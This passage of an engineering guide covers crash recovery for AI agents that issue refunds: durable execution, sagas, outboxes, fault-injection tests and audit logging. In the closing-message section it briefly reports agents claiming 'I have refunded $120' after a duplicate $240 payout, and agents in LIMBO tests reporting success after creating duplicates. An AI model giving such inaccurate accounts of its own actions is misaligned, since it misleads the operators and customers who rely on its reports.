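Restate promises that agents "never lose progress or duplicate work", but this holds only for steps whose results reached the journal. In the same announcement, Restate says it retries failed calls to outside services and lists idempotency for crucial actions as a separate feature. If the response to a refund request is lost, Restate treats the call as failed, and a retry without an idempotency key may issue the refund twice.

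### Which calls the integrations record

An engine can reuse a refund's result only if the integration with the agent framework records that call:

| Integration | Recorded automatically | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal with LangGraph | Each node or task that runs as an activity | Choose a setting for every node and task |
| Restate with OpenAI's Agents SDK | Model calls | Wrap outside calls in a recorded step, as Restate's example does |
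| Temporal with OpenAI's Agents SDK | Model calls | Supply the refund tool as an activity |
| Temporal with Pydantic AI | Model requests and tool calls | Set time limits and retries |
| DBOS with Pydantic AI | Model requests | Mark the refund function as a step |

The entries for Pydantic AI and for Temporal with OpenAI's SDK describe the 2025 releases. Developers should test how the current version resumes after a worker is killed following a harmless tool call.

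Temporal's *LangGraph integration* records a whole node as one activity, so if the node crashes partway through, everything in it still runs again. It also supports `interrupt()` inside activities, where LangGraph's restart rule probably still applies.

Long conversations add another risk. Temporal limits the size of a history, so a long run has to continue as a new execution, taking a cache of earlier results with it. The integration matches calls to cached results by their input. Suppose the customer returns two items that cost $120 each:

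- If only the first refund has run before the changeover, the second call has the same input. It gets the first refund's result, and the customer receives nothing for the second item.
- If both refunds have run and the new execution calls both again, only the first call gets a cached result. The other pays out again.

Adding the ID of each return record to the input prevents both mistakes.

Some versions of LangGraph and Temporal do not work together. *Comparative Framework Analysis* tested a pairing in which a three-node graph failed inside a Temporal workflow because LangGraph tried to read an environment variable. Running the whole graph as a single activity would avoid that error, but Temporal would then have no record of the separate steps, so a 503 error after the refund could restart the entire graph.

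### Logging before acting

Databases have long had to recover from crashes partway through a change. In write-ahead logging, the database records each change in a log before it changes the stored data. After a crash, it uses the log to complete committed transactions and undo the others.

In ARIES, an influential 1992 design by Mohan and colleagues, each page of data stores the number of the last log entry applied to it, so the database can check whether a change has already reached the page. An agent's log has no such link to the payment service, but an idempotency key or a tool call ID in the refund's metadata can provide one.

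Actions outside the system are harder to handle because the system can't undo them. In *Optimistic Recovery in Distributed Systems* (1985), Strom and Yemini let processes continue before their logs were safely stored and roll back after a failure. A system can't roll back a printed page or dispensed cash, so before it releases any output, it must make sure it can recover the state that produced it. A 2002 survey by Elnozahy and colleagues calls this the output commit problem.

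For order 4417, the program should save the model's reply, the approval and the key before it sends the refund. LangGraph's `async` mode can break this rule when a tool needs no approval, because the tool may run before the model's reply is on disk. If the program crashes in between, the model might propose the same $10 voucher again under a new ID.

The transactional outbox applies the same principle to messages. In one database transaction, the program saves the refund's result and adds the confirmation email to a table of outgoing messages. A separate process sends the messages and marks them as sent. The email can't go out before the refund is recorded, and a crash can't lose the email once the refund is recorded. The customer may still receive two copies if the sending process crashes after sending the email but before marking it as sent.

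### Reversing finished steps with sagas

A single database transaction usually can't cover an agent's whole run. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) points out that standard database theory assumes a transaction holds its locks or its view of the data only briefly. But a model may take minutes to reply, and a clerk may take days to approve an action.

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed an alternative in *Sagas* (1987). A saga splits a long job into short transactions, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, and pairs each with a compensating action, *C*₁ to *Cₙ*, that reverses its effect. If *T*₃ fails, the program runs *C*₂ and then *C*₁. For example, if *T*₁ booked a flight and *T*₂ booked a hotel, the program would cancel the hotel and then the flight.

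On order 4417, *T*₁ is the refund and *C*₁ is a new $120 charge. The charge restores the customer's balance, although the card issuer may decline it and the customer will see both entries on the statement. *T*₂ is the email, which has no equivalent reversal. A second email can correct the first, but the customer may already have acted on the first one. Steps that can't be reversed should therefore come last.

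Compensation would be the wrong response to the 503. The shop owes the customer $120, so the refund should stand even if the model's provider is down. Compensation is useful if the customer has received $240, but the program has to confirm that first, because reversing a refund that never went through would cost the customer $120.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) combines sagas with agents that check each other's plans. One of the four benchmark problems it tested in March 2025 involved planning airport pickups before a wedding. When a traffic alert arrived at 1:00 p.m., DeepSeek R1's new plan had a driver leave for the airport at 1:05, although the driver had already arrived there at 12:40. An agent that reissued a completed refund would be making the same kind of mistake, which SagaLLM's permanent log of finished actions is meant to prevent.

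The evaluation gives little evidence that SagaLLM makes payments safer. Chang and Geng present individual plans without success rates, made no real bookings, and used models that are now old. They also say only SagaLLM handled the alert correctly, yet they describe the plan from OpenAI's o1 as feasible.

### Holding actions back until the run is settled

An email can't be unsent, so the agent software can delay it until the rest of the job has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether they are reversible. It runs a refundable booking immediately, but holds an email and tells the agent that the email is queued. If the job succeeds, Atomix sends the email; otherwise, it discards the email and cancels the booking.

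Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that the software should not have sent, because the job failed, timed out or had to stop for another reason:

| Approach | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No transaction layer | 500 |
| Saga | 400 |
| Checkpoint and replay | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email classified as reversible | 300 |

The researchers who tested Atomix built the competing approaches themselves, so the figures don't measure Temporal or LangGraph. Two other approaches also sent no wrong emails after the researchers adapted them to the email tool. This took 30 lines of code for one and 50 for the other, compared with 17 for Atomix.

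Atomix's advantage was much smaller when the task was only to recover from errors. On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix cleanly completed 17 of 30 tasks, checkpoint-and-replay completed 16, and the other approaches completed at most two each.

Holding an action back also leaves the agent without the action's result. If Atomix treats the refund as irreversible, the model gets a "queued" message instead of the refund ID, so it can't put that ID in the email. Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim exactly-once execution after a crash.

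*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has more explicit rules for crashes. It holds all outside actions in an outbox and keeps file changes in a temporary copy until it has checked the whole task. After a crash, waiting actions stay in the outbox. If Cordon had already sent an action, it resends it only with evidence that the first attempt failed. For a refund at failure point 3, that means stopping for a review, which is the right choice when the service has no keys.

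Chen and colleagues mostly tested a different problem, whether Cordon stops harmful actions. They ran 45 workflows containing risks such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. An ordinary agent carried out the harmful action in all 45, and Cordon stopped every one. Cordon also restored the agent's files correctly in all 15 rollback trials. When the tester approved every action, the average task took 31.35 seconds, up from 25.55. None of the reported results covers a payment whose confirmation was lost.

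Another approach is to let the agent go back and try again. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restores the agent's context and files to an earlier point and gives the agent a summary of the failed attempt. On 82 engineering tasks, this raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% without rewinding to 87.8%. Rewinding without the summary lowered it to 51.2%.

AgentRewind can't undo external actions such as refunds. It doesn't repeat actions that came before the restored point, because it reads their results from a log. Actions after that point are missing from the restored context, so if the agent rewinds to before a refund, it depends on its own summary to know that the customer already has the money. Developers should add completed payments to that summary automatically.

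### Eight ways for outside actions to go wrong

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, list eight ways in which a job can leave the outside world in the wrong state. Each could affect order 4417:

| Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The program repeats a refund after a timeout, and the customer receives $240. |
| Missing effect | The program assumes that a refund went through and closes the order, but the customer received nothing. |
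| Orphaned compensation | The program charges $120 to reverse a refund without knowing whether the refund happened. |
| Uncompensated residue | The shop cancels the return but can't recover the $120. |
| Premature action | The confirmation email goes out before the clerk decides, and the clerk refuses the refund. |
| Contaminated action | The agent emails the customer about a replacement item, but another part of the run then cancels the reservation. |
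| Conflicting actions | Two agents mark the order as "refunded" and "exchanged" at the same time. |
| Phantom compensation | The customer reads the email and buys a replacement. The shop then reverses the refund, but the purchase stands. |

The first three can happen at failure points 2 and 3, where the refund's outcome is unknown to the program. Databases that take part in a shared transaction can use a recovery protocol to determine the outcome. Ordinary payment and email tools don't take part in shared transactions, so the outcome remains unknown until the service reports it.

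Trofimov and Novikov also explain that software above the tools can't make the refund and the email happen together, because a crash between the two leaves only one done. Preventing this would require both services to prepare their actions first and then commit them jointly. They judge that Atomix and Cordon each cover only part of the list, and that neither can control how a customer reacts to an email.

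Tool descriptions rarely give developers the information they need to resume an agent safely. MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, but the label can't include an idempotency key or a way to look up an action's outcome. On 27 July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov collected descriptions of 98,291 tools from servers in the official MCP registry. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, and 47.2% of the rest had none of MCP's four standard labels. A developer therefore has to read the payment service's own documentation before connecting a refund tool.

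### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | What it saves | What runs again after a crash | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message history | Model replies and tool results, once the program stores them | Calls without a saved result, if the caller approves them again | Whether those calls took effect |
| Graph checkpoint | The state after each step and the outputs of finished nodes | The unfinished node, from its start | Whether the node's actions took effect |
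| Durable execution | The result of each finished activity or step | Workflow code, and any activity without a recorded result | Whether that activity took effect |
| Database transaction | All of its changes or none | The whole transaction, if it didn't commit | Any action outside the database |
| Saga | Finished steps and the details needed to reverse them | The remaining steps, or the compensating actions | Whether an unanswered step or reversal took effect |

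Durable execution preserves more than the other approaches when an agent makes many calls or waits days for approvals, but the developer has to keep workflow code deterministic, plan for code changes and run or pay for another service. Temporal's LangGraph integration also rejects LangGraph's own retry settings and doesn't support LangGraph's shared data stores inside activities.

The evidence that workflow engines improve reliability is weaker than their marketing suggests. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a before-and-after measurement from Netflix, which uses Temporal for cloud operations. Netflix's team wrote the account, nobody audited it independently, and it doesn't cover agents. For an agent with one refund tool and short runs, a table of saved results and keys in the shop's database may be enough.

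## How to test that recovery is safe

Whichever design a developer picks, a framework's documentation isn't enough evidence that a resumed run won't pay a customer twice. Khan tested five agent frameworks, and no two behaved alike. CrewAI promises to restore a run "without re-running completed work", but Khan found that version 1.15.2 ran finished methods again, including their side effects. LangGraph 1.2.9 reused finished work after an approval pause, but after the operating system killed the process, it repeated work it had already saved.

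Developers therefore need to test their own agent. They can stop the order 4417 run at each failure point, resume it, and count the refunds and emails that actually went out.

### Stopping the run at each failure point

The test needs a fake payment service and a fake mail service. Both run outside the agent's process and write every request and every completed action to a ledger on disk, which survives when the agent crashes. A scripted model replaces the LLM and returns call_a and call_b, then a closing message, so every run takes the same path. Khan's main tests also run without an LLM and use an external ledger as a cross-check.

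The agent issues the refund first and sends the email second. At failure points 1 to 3, the email hasn't started.

| Failure point | How the test stops the run |
|---|---|
| 1 | Kills the agent after it stores the approvals, before it records the start of the refund |
| 2, request lost | The payment service discards the request and never answers; the test kills the agent at the timeout |
| 2, response lost | The payment service pays but never answers; the test kills the agent at the timeout |
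| 2, request late | The payment service holds the request and pays only after the agent has resumed |
| 3 | The payment service pays and answers; the test kills the agent before it saves the result |
| 4 | The agent saves both results; the scripted model returns a 503 |
| 5 | The scripted model sends "I have refunded" and drops the connection |

A naive resume passes the old history and approvals again, without idempotency keys. The recommended procedure checks the records first and repeats the refund only if that is safe. Its expected counts depend on whether the payment service accepts idempotency keys. The last column assumes a service that doesn't accept them and has no published time limit, but has a lookup that shows a refund as soon as it has gone through.

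| Failure point | Naive resume | Recommended, with keys | Recommended, with a lookup only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email |
| 2, request lost | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email | 0 refunds, 0 emails, refund unresolved |
| 2, response lost | 2 refunds, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email |
| 2, request late | 2 refunds, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 0 emails, refund unresolved |
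| 3 | 2 refunds, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email |
| 4 | 2 refunds, 2 emails | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email |
| 5 | 2 refunds, 2 emails | 1 refund, 1 email | 1 refund, 1 email |

The test should count payments only after the payment service has released any request it was holding. Otherwise the count misses the late request, and the naive resume appears to succeed.

In the two unresolved rows, the test should check that call_a is on the list for a person to investigate. It should then enter that person's finding and check that the run ends with one refund and one email. Without this step, a program that never resumes a run after a crash would pass any check for duplicates.

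The naive column is a control. If a naive resume produces only one refund at failure point 3, the test probably stopped the run in the wrong place, or the fake service is preventing the fault from showing. The test order should cost $300, as order 4417 did, so that the service accepts a second partial refund.

The developer should then repeat points 1 to 3 with the email as the interrupted call and the refund's result already saved. A naive resume now issues a second refund every time, because the old approvals cover both calls. The recommended procedure should leave only one refund. If the mail service has neither keys nor a lookup, the program should send the email at point 1 and list it as unresolved at points 2 and 3.

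Another test kills the agent after it records the start of the refund but before it sends the request. A careless recovery may treat that record as proof that the work was done and skip the refund, according to lecture slides from UT Austin. For order 4417, the agent's records match those left by a lost request, so the expected counts are the same as in that case.

### Kill signals, competing workers and real models

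Many test suites simulate a crash by raising an exception, but that lets error handlers run. An agent that relies on `capture_run_messages` could pass such a test and still lose both results in a power cut. Khan also used SIGKILL, a Unix signal that ends a process without letting it clean up. Developers should use it too, and kill the agent several times at each point. According to Khan, a crash between two saves in LangGraph's `sync` mode can leave either of two states on disk, so a single kill may produce only one of them.

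The next test has several workers resume the same approval at once. When Khan did this with LangGraph, every worker carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations, and both workers did so when two ran on separate machines. Khan also built an optional gate that claims the approval in the shared database before any node runs. It let one worker through and refused the rest.

The risk grew with the time the approved action took, so the fake payment service should answer slowly in this test. A slow answer also exposes a fault in some job queues. Netresearch's *ADR-111* (2026), a design record for an agent system, describes workers that renew their claim on a run only between steps. If one tool call outlasts the claim, another worker runs the job again. A guard lets only one worker mark the run as finished, but both can still carry out the action.

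The test should count approval uses as well as refunds. Khan points out that two workers can both use one approval while a safeguard keeps the number of effects at one. The customer on order 4417 would then receive the correct $120, but the fault would remain and would cost money as soon as the developer added a tool without keys.

Once the scripted tests pass, the developer should repeat them with the real model, since a restored model may reword its request, as Zheng and colleagues found. A single run is weak evidence here. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a result from UndoBench in which naive retries after a lost acknowledgment duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. At that rate, one run would miss the fault 47% of the time, and five independent runs would all miss it with probability

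0.47⁵ ≈ 2%.

An agent that duplicates one refund in ten would pass all 30 runs about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). Rarer faults take many more runs to detect.

All these tests are worth repeating after each framework upgrade. Khan notes two LangGraph faults that first appeared in 1.1 releases and were gone by 1.2.9.

### Final messages and success scores

After a naive resume at failure point 4, the history contains only one result for call_a, so the model's closing message is "I have refunded $120" even though the customer has received $240. Agents in Li's LIMBO tests also usually reported success after creating a duplicate.

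The agent's log is better evidence than its message. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, describes a silent failure that users could notice only by comparing the agent's claims with its configuration and tool-call log. But after a crash, the log may also be missing the first refund, and only the payment service's ledger is sure to contain both refunds.

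A benchmark's success score can also miss a duplicate refund. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) checks whether the final data have the required values and whether the agent made at least a minimum number of successful calls. Two refunds would pass both a check for "at least one successful refund" and a check that the order's status is "refunded". A check that the total refunded equals $120 would catch the duplicate, but only if the task's writer thought to include it.

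Tests for recovery should compare exact counts and amounts. The testing tool afterstate works this way. In its sample report, a duplicated request fails the test because the ledger has two entries under one key and the balance has risen by 500 instead of 250.

### What fault-injection tools can reach

Several tools create faults automatically, but they differ in whether the action has already happened when the fault appears.

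*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents a workbench that records an agent's run with its real tools, then reruns the agent with one tool response changed. It replays matching calls from a cache until the agent takes a different path, then sends later calls to the real tools. The agent can see a timeout, as at failure point 2, but the payment service doesn't process that request during the second run. The ledger then has a refund from the first run and perhaps another from a retry, so its total doesn't show what would happen after a real timeout. Since the first run carries out real actions, the developer should connect AgentCheck only to a test service.

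AgentCheck's scoring also favours retries. An agent passes a timeout test if it acknowledges the problem and doesn't invent an answer. With automatic retries added, the weakest agent went from passing 3 of 10 timeout tests to passing all 10. But the same retries could refund a customer twice if the first refund went through and its response was lost.

AgentCheck is more useful for testing how an agent interprets the result of a search for the refund. One of the faults it introduces makes a tool return an empty response, and the agent passes if it treats this as missing data rather than as a "no". Five agents passed an average of 4.2 of these 10 tests, and two of the five passed only one. All five used older models such as GPT-4.1 mini, so current models may do better.

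ToolMisuseBench has 6,800 simulated tasks, including record-keeping and scheduling, and uses five kinds of fault. It applies each fault before the tool runs, so a call that times out has had no effect and is safe to repeat. An agent that always retries could do well on these tests and still refund order 4417 twice if the first refund went through before the call timed out.

MCP-Injector, described in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), sits between the agent and its tool servers. It can pass a call to the real server and then corrupt the response, so that, for example, a refund goes through but the agent receives a garbled answer. Its timing faults act before the call reaches the server or replace the call. It also logs every fault, which helps developers compare the agent's behaviour with the payment ledger.

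| Tool | Closest match to a stopped refund | What the developer still has to build |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCheck | The timeout that the agent sees at point 2 | A payment record that matches the timeout |
| ToolMisuseBench | Point 2, with the request lost | Lost responses and late requests |
| MCP-Injector | Point 2, with the request lost, or a garbled response after payment | A timeout after payment |

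All three act on tool calls, so they don't cover failure points 4 and 5, which are failures of the model request. They also aren't designed to kill the agent and resume it from saved state. The developer needs a script for both kinds of test.

### What to log in production

Tests can't cover every fault, so the program also needs a log for finding and explaining duplicates. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, recommends writing an entry before each action that records the request, who made it, why, and the current state. For order 4417, that state is "$0 refunded". If the refund total is later $240 and the log contains one refund of $120, the other $120 probably came from outside the agent or from an attempt that left no entry.

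| Field | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation ID and run ID | Order 4417 conversation, `run_3` | Which attempt sent the request |
| Tool call ID and arguments | `call_a`, $120 | Whether the model proposed the refund again |
| Approval use | The clerk's approval, second use | Whether anyone approved this attempt |
| Idempotency key | The key saved for `return_88` | Whether the service could recognise a repeat |
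| Service receipt | The refund ID, and whether the response was a replay | Whether money moved again |
| Resume count | 2 | Whether the request followed a restart |

The program should refuse to issue a refund if it can't write the first entry. In the system Netresearch describes, a function for recording steps logged storage errors and continued. This was harmless while every tool only read data, but Netresearch listed it as a problem to fix before adding the first tool that makes changes.

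If a customer reports receiving $240, these fields usually narrow down the cause:

| What the records show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| One tool call ID, one approval used twice | A restart reused the old approvals |
| Two tool call IDs, each with its own approval | The model proposed the refund again, and a clerk approved both |
| One tool call ID, two keys | The program built the key from the current run ID |
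| One key, two refund IDs | The key had expired, or the service ignored it |
| One log entry, two refunds at the payment service | A request from outside the agent, or a retry below the level of the log |

### Checks that can run continuously

Killing the agent belongs in a test environment. Checks that only read records can run on the live system, for example every hour:

- Compare the payment service's list of refunds with the log. Raise an alert for two refunds on one return record, or a refund with no entry.
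- Find actions that started more than a few minutes ago and still have no result.
- Find approvals with more than one use.
- Find conversations that the program has resumed more than, say, three times.

The comparison with the payment service is the most valuable check because it doesn't depend on the agent having saved everything. It finds a duplicate only after the money has moved, but the shop can then contact the customer before they notice the second payment.

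A search for repeated calls is easier to set up, but in the AppWorld runs that Trofimov and Novikov studied, such a rule found 75% of duplications and only 41% of all harm. The rest of the harm included deleted user data and orders for the wrong product. To catch such mistakes, someone has to compare the agent's actions with what the customer asked for. For refunds, a clerk could check a weekly sample against the items customers sent back.
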